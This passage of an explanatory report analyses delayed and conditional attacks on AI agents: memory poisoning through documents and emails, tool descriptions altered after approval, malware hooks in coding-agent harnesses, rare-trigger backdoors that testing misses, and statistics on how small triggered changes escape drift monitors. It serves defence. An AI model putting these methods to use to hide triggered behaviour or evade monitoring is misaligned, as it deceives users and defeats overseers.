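The paper's estimated end-to-end rate of 27.5% for Gemini on unrelated requests is probably much too high. Many memory systems retrieve by similarity and always return a fixed number of the closest matches, however poor. In a store of 40 to 60 memories, this brought up nearly every harmful agent instruction, even for unrelated requests. To estimate the end-to-end rate, the researchers used how often the agent acted on retrieved memories in tests with a separate retrieval model. In those tests, the agent acted on five of just 12 retrieved memories.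 The retrieval model had picked those 12 because they looked relevant, so they were also the most likely to influence the agent. When the researchers instead put every memory into the prompt, the end-to-end rate was 7%.

A model that ignores a false memory usually does so without telling the user, and the memory remains stored. The user gets a normal answer and has no reason to check the stored memories. The same entry can take effect a month later, when a request is more closely related to its subject.

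### Agents that save their own email

In *Hidden in Memory*, a user had to give the assistant a poisoned document. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied an office agent that processes emails and calendar invitations as they arrive, so an attacker only needs to send a message. In one of their examples, an email falsely announces that a colleague has a new email address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

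Torres and colleagues call the attack GhostWriter and tested 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems and four models. The models were smaller or older than those in *Hidden in Memory*. On average, about 98% of attempts got the planted content into memory, and the content changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of the cases where it was retrieved. The share of all attempts that changed behaviour should therefore be somewhat lower.

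The 98% has little to do with the models, because these memory systems are designed to save nearly everything. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite messages before saving them, lost any of the planted content. ExpeL also had the lowest activation rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores past tasks as examples to learn from, and agents seem less likely to treat an example as a fact. But ExpeL still isn't a safe choice, since it followed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time.

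Both teams assume an attacker with much less access than earlier work did. AgentPoison, published in 2024, showed that an attacker could hijack an agent's actions by poisoning its memory store, but as Torres and colleagues point out, that attacker needed direct write access to the store. Two years later, an attacker could poison an agent's memory by sending an email.

### Keeping false memories out

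The easiest defence to add is a paragraph in the standing instructions that tells the model not to save something just because a document contains an instruction to save it. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried this, Gemini stopped saving false memories, but GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the false memories meant to change the conversation.

An automatically optimised version of the paragraph cut GPT-5.5's rate to 1.2% and Kimi's to 6.2%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. Combining simple instructions with clear marking of outside documents as untrusted was more robust, keeping the rate below 4% for four of the six models with or without adaptation. But GPT-5.4 still saved up to 26.4% of the false memories, and DeepSeek saved more than half.

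An organisation that chose its defence from tests on Gemini would therefore badly misjudge how well it works on DeepSeek. The adapted attack did worse than the original in some tests, so these figures may understate what a more skilful attacker could do.

Defenders can also examine the document before the assistant reads it. The best scanner Pulipaka and colleagues tested was very good at locating the attack text, and probes of a model's internal activity also distinguished poisoned documents from clean ones well.

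General filters for prompt injection are a poor substitute, because a false memory needn't contain a command. The email about the colleague's new address, for example, only makes a false statement. Torres and colleagues found that one filter trained to detect prompt injection caught none of their attacks. When they asked a general-purpose model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as information. To catch the rest, a defender has to check where a claim came from and whether that source is entitled to make it.

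Torres and colleagues built their own defence, AM-Sentry, around that idea. It scores each item for trustworthiness and possible harm before saving it, and can check memories again on retrieval. With three of the four models, the strictest saving rules let an average of 15% of the attacks into memory. The small Llama model couldn't apply the rules properly and let in 77%. Adding the retrieval check reduced the share of attacks that changed an agent's behaviour to below 12%, or to 20% with Llama, with little loss of usefulness. However, they did not test AM-Sentry against attackers who knew about it, and Kimi's jump from 6.2% to 64.6% shows how much difference such knowledge can make.

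### Tools that change after approval

A tool description can also outlast a conversation. If the harness fetches the description again each session, whoever controls the tool can change the wording after the user has approved it. For example, a user might approve a calendar tool in March and see the same name in June, but its description might now include an instruction to send the tool a copy of every contract the model reads. Matsuoka lists tool descriptions, plugins, startup instructions and *hooks* (commands that a harness runs automatically at a certain event) among the places where an attacker can keep a conditional instruction without changing the model's weights.

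Approving a tool or package by name is a weakness because its contents can change later. Software developers deal with this by pinning, which means accepting one exact version of a package and reviewing any change before moving to another. The same practice makes sense for tool descriptions. However, a pinned version also misses security fixes, and pinning doesn't help if the approved version already contains a delayed payload.

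Nine packages on NuGet, the public registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, contained time-delayed destructive code. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) described them on 6 November 2025 for the security company Socket. A single account had published them in 2023 and 2024, and people had downloaded them 9,488 times. Each package worked as advertised, with about 20 malicious lines among thousands of useful ones. The same account had also published three harmless packages, which made it look more trustworthy.

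Most of the nine packages work with databases. They compare the current date with a trigger date, 8 August 2027 in one package and 29 November 2028 in others. After that date, every database query has a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program.

Pandya suggests that the randomness would make the crashes look like ordinary faults. That is plausible for a program that queries its database a few times a day. A busy program would crash too soon to escape notice, since with a 20% chance of a crash at each query, it has only about a 1% chance of getting through 20 queries. By Pandya's calculation, an online shop that makes 100 queries a minute would fail within about three seconds, and presumably again after each restart. The long delay hides the attack better, because the developer who installed the package in 2024 may have left the company by 2027, and perhaps nobody else knows why it is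 there.

The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, was for communicating with Siemens industrial controllers and had two payloads. The first could crash the program from the moment of installation until 6 June 2028. The second began 30 to 90 minutes after the program started, and discarded about 80% of the commands that wrote data to the controller without reporting an error. Because of that delay, a 15-minute test would not have revealed any missing commands.

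These packages had nothing to do with AI, but coding agents also install packages, and this kind of trigger works the same whether a person or an agent installs the package. The registry no longer offers the malicious packages, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. As of early December 2026, the first trigger date for copies already built into other programs is still eight months away.

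### A malicious update to Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon's AI coding assistant, the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the attacker obtained an access token with overly broad permissions and used it to add code to the extension's public repository. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

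The malicious code in the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code was set to run when the extension started, with no other condition. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, it would then try to call Amazon's command-line agent. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the aim was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS found that the code contained a syntax error and never ran successfully, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment. The company revoked the credentials, withdrew the compromised version and released a clean one.

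This attack involved little delay, since the payload would have run the next time somebody opened the editor. It is relevant here because approving one version of a tool does not make later versions safe. A developer who had carefully assessed the extension in the spring could have received the malicious version in July as a routine update from the same trusted publisher. The usual checks let the code through, and the attacker's mistake prevented the damage. Testing the model behind Amazon Q would not have detected the attack, because the attacker had changed only the extension.

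### Worms that wipe a machine when they lose access

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. The original appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The worms steal access keys from developers' machines and use them to publish infected versions of the packages those developers maintain.

The Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm, which spread in late November 2025, had a conditional payload. It posted stolen credentials to public GitHub repositories and spread further through npm. If it found no working credentials for either service, it tried to destroy the files in the user's home directory. A defender could therefore trigger the destruction by cutting off the worm's access.

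heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that a successor called Mini Shai-Hulud has been active since 29 April 2026. Its largest wave began on 11 May, when it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project in six minutes, according to TanStack's own review as reported in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The wave eventually affected more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the Python package registry.

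This version would also wipe the machine if somebody revoked a token it had stolen, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026), which summarises the findings of several security companies. heise online relayed advice to replace all access keys immediately, but doing so while the worm is still running on a machine could trigger the wipe, so it seems safer to stop the worm first.

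An attack can also be delayed without a planted rule, when somebody holds on to a stolen credential that still works. This happened to the software company Grafana Labs. The worm's code ran on its systems on the evening of 11 May, and the company replaced the credentials it believed had leaked. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) acknowledges that it missed one. Sixty hours later, when the company thought its clean-up was complete, somebody used that credential, then copied all of the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs refused to pay. Its investigation, and a separate one by the security firm Mandiant, found no tampering with the code that its users receive.

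The AI company Mistral was also affected. Its advisory (Mistral, 2026) traces the problem to one developer's device and reports no effect on the company's wider infrastructure. Infected versions of its software were available for roughly three hours on each registry. The npm versions didn't work because they referred to a file that didn't exist.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) records that the Python version did work, and that its malicious code ran on Linux as soon as a program imported the package. Borecraft (2026), a less authoritative source, adds that the destructive part depended on the machine's region and a one-in-six chance. If so, an analyst who ran the package once in a test environment would most likely have seen no deletion, even in the right region.

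### Hooks that run when a coding agent starts

Mini Shai-Hulud also targeted the harnesses of AI coding agents. It added hooks to Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Visual Studio Code, and these hooks survive a computer restart, according to Walton (2026) in *Mini Shai Hulud*. Hooks are a legitimate feature that a team might use, for example, to load its project notes whenever a session begins.

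The worm's hook ran at the start of every session, with all the agent's permissions and before the user typed anything. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* explains that the hook showed no message and asked for no confirmation. The worm also searched the machine for other projects with settings for these tools and added the same hook to them. A developer who deleted the infected package could therefore still run the malicious code by starting a session in a project that had never used the package.

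The trigger in this attack is something developers do every day. Its purpose is to run the payload again after an incomplete clean-up, rather than to hide it from testers as a rare date would. The harness runs the command without any decision by the model, so even a model that refused every harmful request would not have prevented the attack.

The method for Visual Studio Code came from an earlier campaign that researchers had found in more than 1,900 public repositories, while the hook for Claude Code was new, according to OpenSourceMalware. Amazon's assistant had a related weakness, which the company fixed in June 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that could let commands in a project's settings run automatically once the user had agreed to trust the project. Asking users for that agreement gives little protection if they click through the prompt every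 time they open a folder.

Later worms did not need an infected package. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how one called Miasma infected 32 packages on 1 June 2026 and another 57 on 3 June, then bypassed package registries in a later wave. Fogel (2026) reports in *Your agents answer to Hades* that Miasma's successor ran as soon as a developer opened an infected repository in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or Visual Studio Code, and that the campaign reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories. A developer who checked every package before installing it would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious instructions were in the project's settings for its coding tools. To find them, the developer would have had to read those settings before opening the project in any of the four tools.

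## Why testing before release misses a rare condition

Nobody can read a rule in a model's weights the way a developer can read a project's settings, so testers usually run the model on many inputs and look for bad outputs. This works well for common faults but often misses a backdoor whose trigger rarely appears among the test inputs.

### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose a share *p* of the possible test inputs meets the trigger condition. One randomly chosen input misses the condition with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independently chosen inputs all miss it with probability

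$$
P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n
$$

To have a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once, the tester needs to bring this down to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

$$
n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}
$$

| Share of test inputs that meet the condition | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
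| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,000,000 |
| None | 100% | No number is enough |

If a trigger appears in one input out of 100,000, a tester who runs 10,000 tests will probably see nothing wrong. If the model then handles a million similar requests a day, the trigger will appear in about ten of them.

If *n* tests produce no payload, the same formula lets the tester be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 such tests, the trigger could still appear in up to about three of every 10,000 inputs, or 300 requests a day in the same example.

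These figures are optimistic because they assume that the payload always follows the trigger and that the tester always recognises the payload. If the payload occurs in only a share *s* of triggered trials, and the tester notices only a share *r* of the payloads, then *p* × *s* × *r* replaces *p*. With an attack success rate (*s*) of 20%, the tester needs 1.5 million tests instead of 300,000. If the payload is also a subtle code flaw, and the reviewer spots only half of such flaws (*r* = 50%), the number rises to three million.

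The tests also have to be independent. Someone who tests 10,000 prompts made by filling different names into 100 templates has run far fewer than 10,000 useful tests, because a trigger that depends on the topic will appear in either all or none of the prompts made from a given template.

The last row of the table applies to conditions based on dates. If every test runs with today's date in the prompt, no input can meet a condition set for next year, so *p* is exactly zero and more tests don't help unless the tester changes the date.

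### What makes a trigger rarer

An attacker can make a trigger rare without using anything unusual, by requiring several ordinary conditions at once. Suppose a rule applies only when a request concerns an invoice (1 request in 100), is in Portuguese (1 in 50) and goes to an agent with a payment tool (1 in 20). If these conditions are independent, the share of requests that meet all three is

$$
\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}
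$$

In 10,000 tests, the tester would see about 100 invoices, 200 requests in Portuguese and 500 uses of an agent with a payment tool, but probably never all three together. In the accounts department of a Brazilian company, however, these conditions tend to occur together, and most requests may meet all three. The *p* in the formula describes the test inputs, so a trigger that is extremely rare in testing can still occur every day for the intended victim.

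Testing combinations systematically is not much easier than testing at random. A list of 1,000 ordinary business terms contains about 166 million different sets of three. A prompt with 20 of the terms covers 1,140 sets at once, but covering every set would still take more than 145,000 such prompts. A model also may not react to a jumble of terms as it would to a normal request.

Each turn of a conversation multiplies the possibilities again. With ten choices at each turn, there are 1,000 possible conversations of three turns and ten billion of ten turns. Many test sets consist of single questions, so *p* is zero for any rule that depends on what happened over several turns.

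Testing before release also can't find a trigger that exists only where the system will be used. For example, a developer can't test a model with the name of a customer's internal database if the developer doesn't know that name. Matsuoka considers exhaustive testing particularly difficult when the trigger involves a tool's name, a set of permissions or the content of an email, because the possible combinations then depend on the whole system around the model.

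The formula also fails for counting rules, because one test can affect the next. Ding and colleagues describe a hypothetical financial chatbot that starts recommending a certain stock only after people have asked about that stock 10,000 times. A tester who spread 10,000 such questions evenly over 100 fresh copies of the chatbot would raise each copy's count to only 100.

A model may also react to signs that it is being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

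### What a good benchmark score shows

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions, so a rare trigger barely affects it. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the expected number that meet a 1-in-100,000 condition is 0.01. Even if one question met it and the model answered wrongly as a result, the score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. For a model that answers about 80% of questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

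The attacker also wants the backdoored model to score well. A test result is evidence against a backdoor only to the extent that clean models are more likely to produce it than backdoored ones. Suppose that 95 out of 100 clean models would pass a benchmark, and so would 94 out of 100 models with a competently planted backdoor. Passing then reduces the odds of a backdoor by about 1%. The pass rates can be this close when the benchmark doesn't contain the trigger. For example, a coding benchmark that never states the year would not have activated the 2024 rule in the sleeper-agent experiments.

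A benchmark can still reveal damage that the attacker caused by accident, but *Sleeper Cell* showed that such damage is hard to distinguish from the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Developers' tests can also miss rare failures that nobody planted, because test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send popular models billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate from a small test how bad the worst query in a much larger deployment would be.

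The method uses the fact that a query can come close to causing a failure. A model's answers vary, so if someone submits the same query many times, some share of the answers may be harmful. Jones and colleagues call this share the query's elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if the tester tries it once, but such small probabilities add up. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

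$$
1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - q_i)
$$

The highest probabilities usually contribute most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues tried to predict those. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. They found that its values often lie close to a straight line when plotted like this, with constants *c* and *k*:

$$
-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big) \approx c + k \ln n
$$

They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment. For example, if one query in 100 reaches 0.001% and one in 1,000 reaches 0.007%, the line predicts that one in 100,000 will reach about 0.1%.

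Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the worst query were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest-risk ones, was too low 72% of the time.

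A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is still useful if it shows that a failure absent from 900 queries is likely in 90,000. Such a forecast depends on a smooth tail, meaning that elicitation probabilities rise gradually from the worst queries in a small test to the worst ones in a large deployment. A planted trigger can break this assumption. If the model recognises its trigger precisely, the elicitation probability is close to one for every query with the trigger and close to zero for every query without it, even one that differs by a single word. In the example above, suppose that one query in 100,000 contains a trigger that works 99% of the time. The worst query then has an elicitation probability of 99%, but the forecast is still 0.1% because the smaller test contained no sign of the jump.

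The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting realistic queries in a small public trial, but acknowledge that this doesn't account for changes over time. A trial in March contains no queries from the following January, so it can't help detect an attack triggered by a January date.

Some backdoors are less precise, which makes them easier to detect. The *Sleeper Cell* agent made malicious requests at a rate of 0.7% before its trigger year. At that rate, 500 tests would have a 97% chance of catching it at least once, even if the tester never set the year to 2026. The backdoor triggered by input length in *MetaBackdoor* activated gradually around its threshold, so forecasting might give some warning of it. However, Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasting method on planted backdoors, and an attacker has a strong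 incentive to make the trigger more precise.

### Finding the condition in ordinary software

Malware analysts have had the same problem for decades. One version of the NetSky email worm was set to attack on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 a.m. An analyst who ran the worm with the computer's clock set to a random hour between 2000 and 2009 would hit those three hours about once in 29,000 runs, and would need about 88,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack.

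Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, called random testing hopelessly inefficient and built MineSweeper, a tool that works out the trigger condition by analyzing the program. To find a date trigger, MineSweeper runs the program but treats the date as an unknown. Whenever the program compares the date with another value, the tool records what would have to be true for each of the two possible outcomes. A solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then looks for a date that leads to each outcome. The tool runs the program with any dates the solver finds so the analyst can watch what happens.

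MineSweeper took nine minutes to find the NetSky condition, which consisted of six comparisons. It took 28 minutes to find two attack dates in another worm, MyDoom, and the date on which that worm would stop spreading. The tool suggests which kinds of input to treat as unknown, but the analyst has to choose them. Brumley and colleagues also point out that no tool can find every trigger in every program. Such a tool could decide whether any given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which has been proved unsolvable.

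*TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) searches Android apps for hidden conditions without running them. The paper gives the example of a navigation app for soldiers that shows the shortest route until a certain date and a longer one afterwards. The app needs only the same permissions as any navigation app, so a search for suspicious actions would find nothing. TriggerScope instead looks for suspicious conditions, such as a comparison of the date, the phone's location or a text message with a fixed value. It flags the app if such a condition controls a sensitive operation.

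The tool found the trigger in all 14 malicious apps in the test and flagged 35 of 9,313 apps from Google's app store, a false positive rate of 0.38%. Two of those 35 alarms were arguably correct. One of the two apps would unlock the phone for anyone who texted it a particular long code. Fourteen malicious apps is a small sample, however. By the same formula as before, a tool that misses 19% of such apps would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 14.

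Defenders can use methods like these on the software around a model, for example to find date checks like those in the malicious NuGet packages. The methods don't work on a rule in the model's weights, because a language model does its multiplications and additions through the same layers whatever date is in the prompt.

### Conditions stored only as a hash

Even in ordinary software, an attacker can store a condition in a form that analysts can't read. A hash function turns any input into a short value, and recovering the input from that value is practically impossible. A program can therefore store only the hash of its trigger and recognise the trigger by hashing each new input and checking for a match. Brumley and colleagues acknowledged that their solver might fail on such a condition.

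Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) automated this technique in *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* to study how defenders could respond. Their tool also encrypted the payload with a key derived from the trigger, so an analyst who forced the program past the check would get only meaningless code. The tool concealed 87 of the 92 triggers in seven malicious programs.

A defender can still find the trigger by guessing if there are few enough possibilities. Fifty years contain only about 18,000 days, and a computer can hash all of them almost instantly. Sharif and colleagues recommend this kind of search for dates. Of the 87 concealed triggers, 28 depended on whole numbers, which a defender could also try one by one, though this would take longer. The other 59 depended on text, such as a password or a command, which is impossible to guess if it is long enough. Hashing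 is also hard to use for a condition like "any time after 8 August 2027", because hashes don't preserve the order of dates.

Attackers have used this approach in practice. Part of Gauss, malware that the security company Kaspersky analysed in 2012, tried to decrypt its payload with text found on the infected computer, and ran the payload only if that worked. Kaspersky's researchers had the program but not a computer containing the right text. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains that they could not break the encryption and asks cryptologists and mathematicians for help.

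### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that cryptography can hide a trigger in a trained model too. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company is malicious and keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount. Without the key, the bank is very unlikely to find the trigger, however many tests it can practically run.

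The company can do this to any classifier with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The company adds a signature check alongside the original classifier. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision.

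Producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible, so the bank can't find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. In the formula, *p* is so small that no feasible number of tests is enough, and choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

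This guarantee covers tests that compare inputs and outputs. Someone who looks inside the classifier might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

They also proved a stronger result for two types of very simple neural network, which have a single layer of random weights between input and output. The company chooses weights that look random but contain a secret pattern, and otherwise trains the network honestly on the bank's own data. No efficient method can tell the resulting network from a clean one, even with access to every weight and all the training data, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

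The theorems rule out an efficient test that could certify any classifier from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues go further and conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true of the backdoors they constructed but should not be extended to all backdoors, since they themselves suggest that an attacker who poisons the training data is likely to leave detectable traces.

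The results also don't show that a backdoor in an ordinary language model can withstand every inspection of its weights. The proof that accounts for such inspection covers networks with one layer of random weights, while a language model has many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. They did show that an attacker using a signature-based backdoor can rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

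A date is also much easier to guess than a cryptographic key. The signature proof depends on a trigger that nobody could guess, but a tester who suspects a date trigger can try every day of the next 50 years in about 18,000 runs. If the rule also requires a certain topic, the tester needs that many runs for each possible topic.

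## Why monitoring misses a change in the model's decision rule

Monitoring a system in use has an advantage over testing it before release, because nobody has to guess the trigger. A well-chosen trigger will eventually appear in real traffic, and the system's logs may then record the payload. The logs will also record very many harmless cases, so whether anyone notices the payload depends on what the monitor measures and what it compares the result with.

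### What logic drift means

The term logic drift has no standard meaning. Here it means a change in the rule that turns a system's inputs into actions. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) lists the inability to recognise logic drift among the weaknesses that let delayed attacks run in periods of low vigilance, but does not define the term. *Last Layer Logits to Logic* (2025) uses the term for a reasoning error models make when answering questions from a database of linked facts.

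Two older terms, data drift and concept drift, are better established. The table compares all three for an assistant that decides on expense claims, where *x* is a claim, *y* is the correct decision and *a* is the assistant's decision.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The inputs, $P(x)$ | After a conference, many more staff claim for hotels |
| Concept drift | The right answer, $P(y \mid x)$ | The company lowers its hotel limit, so some claims that were acceptable last month no longer are |
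| Logic drift | The system's action, $P(a \mid x)$ | The limit stays the same, but the assistant starts approving claims above it from one supplier |

Usage varies even for the older terms. A survey cited in *TRACE* (2026) defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, which would include the conference.

Strictly speaking, a backdoored model's decision rule doesn't change when the backdoor activates. In Matsuoka's formula, both policies are present from the start, and the trigger selects between them. Whether the activation looks like logic drift therefore depends on what the monitor records as input. If it records each claim but not the date in the prompt, the log will show the same claim getting different decisions in December and January, and the rule will appear to have changed. If it also records the date, an analyst could describe the activation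 as a change in the inputs.

Some related terms define drift relative to an agent's purpose rather than its earlier behaviour. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) defines intent drift as behaviour that violates a profile of what the agent is supposed to do. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), behavioural drift begins at the step after which the agent's actions no longer match any acceptable way of doing the task. An agent that misbehaves from its first day has drifted by these definitions, but it shows no logic drift. Because a harmless software update that changes an agent's decisions also counts as logic drift, someone still has to find out whether a change detected by a monitor was an attack.

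### What production monitors track

Most production monitors track some combination of inputs, outputs, error rate and response time. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that standard drift tools, such as those from Evidently AI, Arize and WhyLabs, are built for structured inputs and simple outputs like a category or a number. These drift tools are poorly suited to agents, which write text and make a series of decisions using tools.

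Response times and software errors reveal very little about a model's decisions. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it occasionally ignores this instruction. Every reply still arrives on time and without an error message, so nobody notices for weeks.

The rate of wrong decisions would be more informative, but measuring it requires the right answers, which often arrive late. In card fraud, customers may take days or weeks to report a payment they didn't make. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested what monitors can detect in the meantime, using about 590,000 transactions and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators caught every case in which the inputs changed. It caught none in which only the inputs' relation to fraud changed, because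 a score computed from the inputs can't reflect that change.

Logic drift should be easier to detect than concept drift in one respect, because the system's actions are in the log immediately. A defender can compare them with earlier actions on similar inputs without waiting to learn the right answers. AWS advises teams to track such behaviour, for example which tools an agent selects and how often it passes a case to a person.

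Monitoring has missed changes in large commercial models even when no attacker was trying to hide them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a case from March 2023 in which GPT-4 began to follow instructions and write code differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. No production alert had fired when the change came to light on developer forums about a week later.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased the number. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the fault ended on 4 September and that user reports helped identify the problems. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers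 well from isolated mistakes. Even at its initial rate, this fault affected far more requests than an attack with a rare trigger needs to affect.

### Ten cases among 100,000 requests

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and an automatic check flags 1% of them as suspicious. If the requests are independent, the daily count of flagged requests averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of

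$$
\sqrt{100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 31.5
$$

If a monitor flags an average of 1,000 requests a day and a backdoor adds ten more, the average rises to 1,010. That is a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, and ordinary days often differ by more than that.

The defender can pool several days. Over *n* days the trigger adds 10*n* flagged requests, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of *n*. A common alarm level is three standard deviations, or three sigma, and the expected shift reaches it when

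$$
\frac{10n}{31.5\sqrt{n}} = 3, \qquad n \approx 90
$$

After 90 days the payload has run 900 times, yet the chance of an alarm is only about 50%, because random variation is as likely to push the total below the alarm level as above it. A 95% chance takes about 214 days. The calculation also assumes that the defender knows the normal average exactly and that nothing else affects the count, but real traffic changes with weekends, product launches and school holidays. If these raise the standard deviation to 100, a 50% chance of an alarm takes 900 days instead of 90, even if the variation on different days is independent.

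Many companies use a drift score called the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category with a baseline:

$$
\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}
$$

Here $p_i$ is the baseline share of category *i* and $q_i$ is the current share. With two categories, flagged and not flagged, the trigger gives

$$
(0.0101 - 0.01)\ln\frac{0.0101}{0.01} + (0.9899 - 0.99)\ln\frac{0.9899}{0.99} \approx 0.000001
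$$

A common alarm level is 0.1, about 100,000 times higher. To reach it, the daily count would have to rise from 1,000 to roughly 6,300. Many financial companies wait for 0.2, a level that Solozobov says has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. Pooling more days doesn't help, because the index measures the size of a change, not how certain it is. On a typical day, random variation alone moves the index about ten times as far as this trigger does.

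### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is better suited to small, lasting changes. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. Instead of judging each day separately, it adds up the deviations:

$$
C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - 1{,}005\big)
$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of flagged requests on day *t*, and 1,005 is halfway between the normal average and the average with the trigger. The total tends to fall back to zero unless the trigger is present, in which case it rises by about five a day on average.

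By a standard approximation, a cumulative sum with an alarm level of 334 gives one false alarm about every two years and detects the trigger after 55 days on average. A daily three-sigma alarm for unusually high counts has the same false alarm rate but takes about 270 days. Even with the cumulative sum, the payload runs about 550 times before the alarm.

The test is just as sensitive to harmless changes. If the service grows by 1%, the count also rises from 1,000 to 1,010, and the alarm sounds after the same 55 days. Measuring the share of flagged requests instead of the count prevents this false alarm, but a new customer whose ordinary requests look slightly more suspicious than average can still cause one.

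### Looking in the right slice

The same ten cases are obvious in a small enough group of requests. Suppose they all involve one payment tool that agents use in 50 requests a day. The check normally flags one of these requests every two days, but now it flags ten in a day. The probability of ten or more flags in a day by chance is about seven in 100 billion. The stability index for this group is about 0.6, well above both alarm levels.

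A defender who doesn't know the trigger won't know to check the payment tool specifically and has to monitor many slices at once. Suppose the service has 2,000 customers who each send 50 requests a day, and each customer is a slice. A three-sigma alarm then sounds whenever the check flags three of a customer's requests in a day. This happens by chance for 1.4% of customers, which produces about 28 false alarms a day. AWS warns that treating every anomaly as urgent leads teams to ignore the genuine ones. Raising the threshold to seven flagged requests cuts the false alarms to about one every two years. The alarm would still detect ten cases from one customer, but it would usually miss five.

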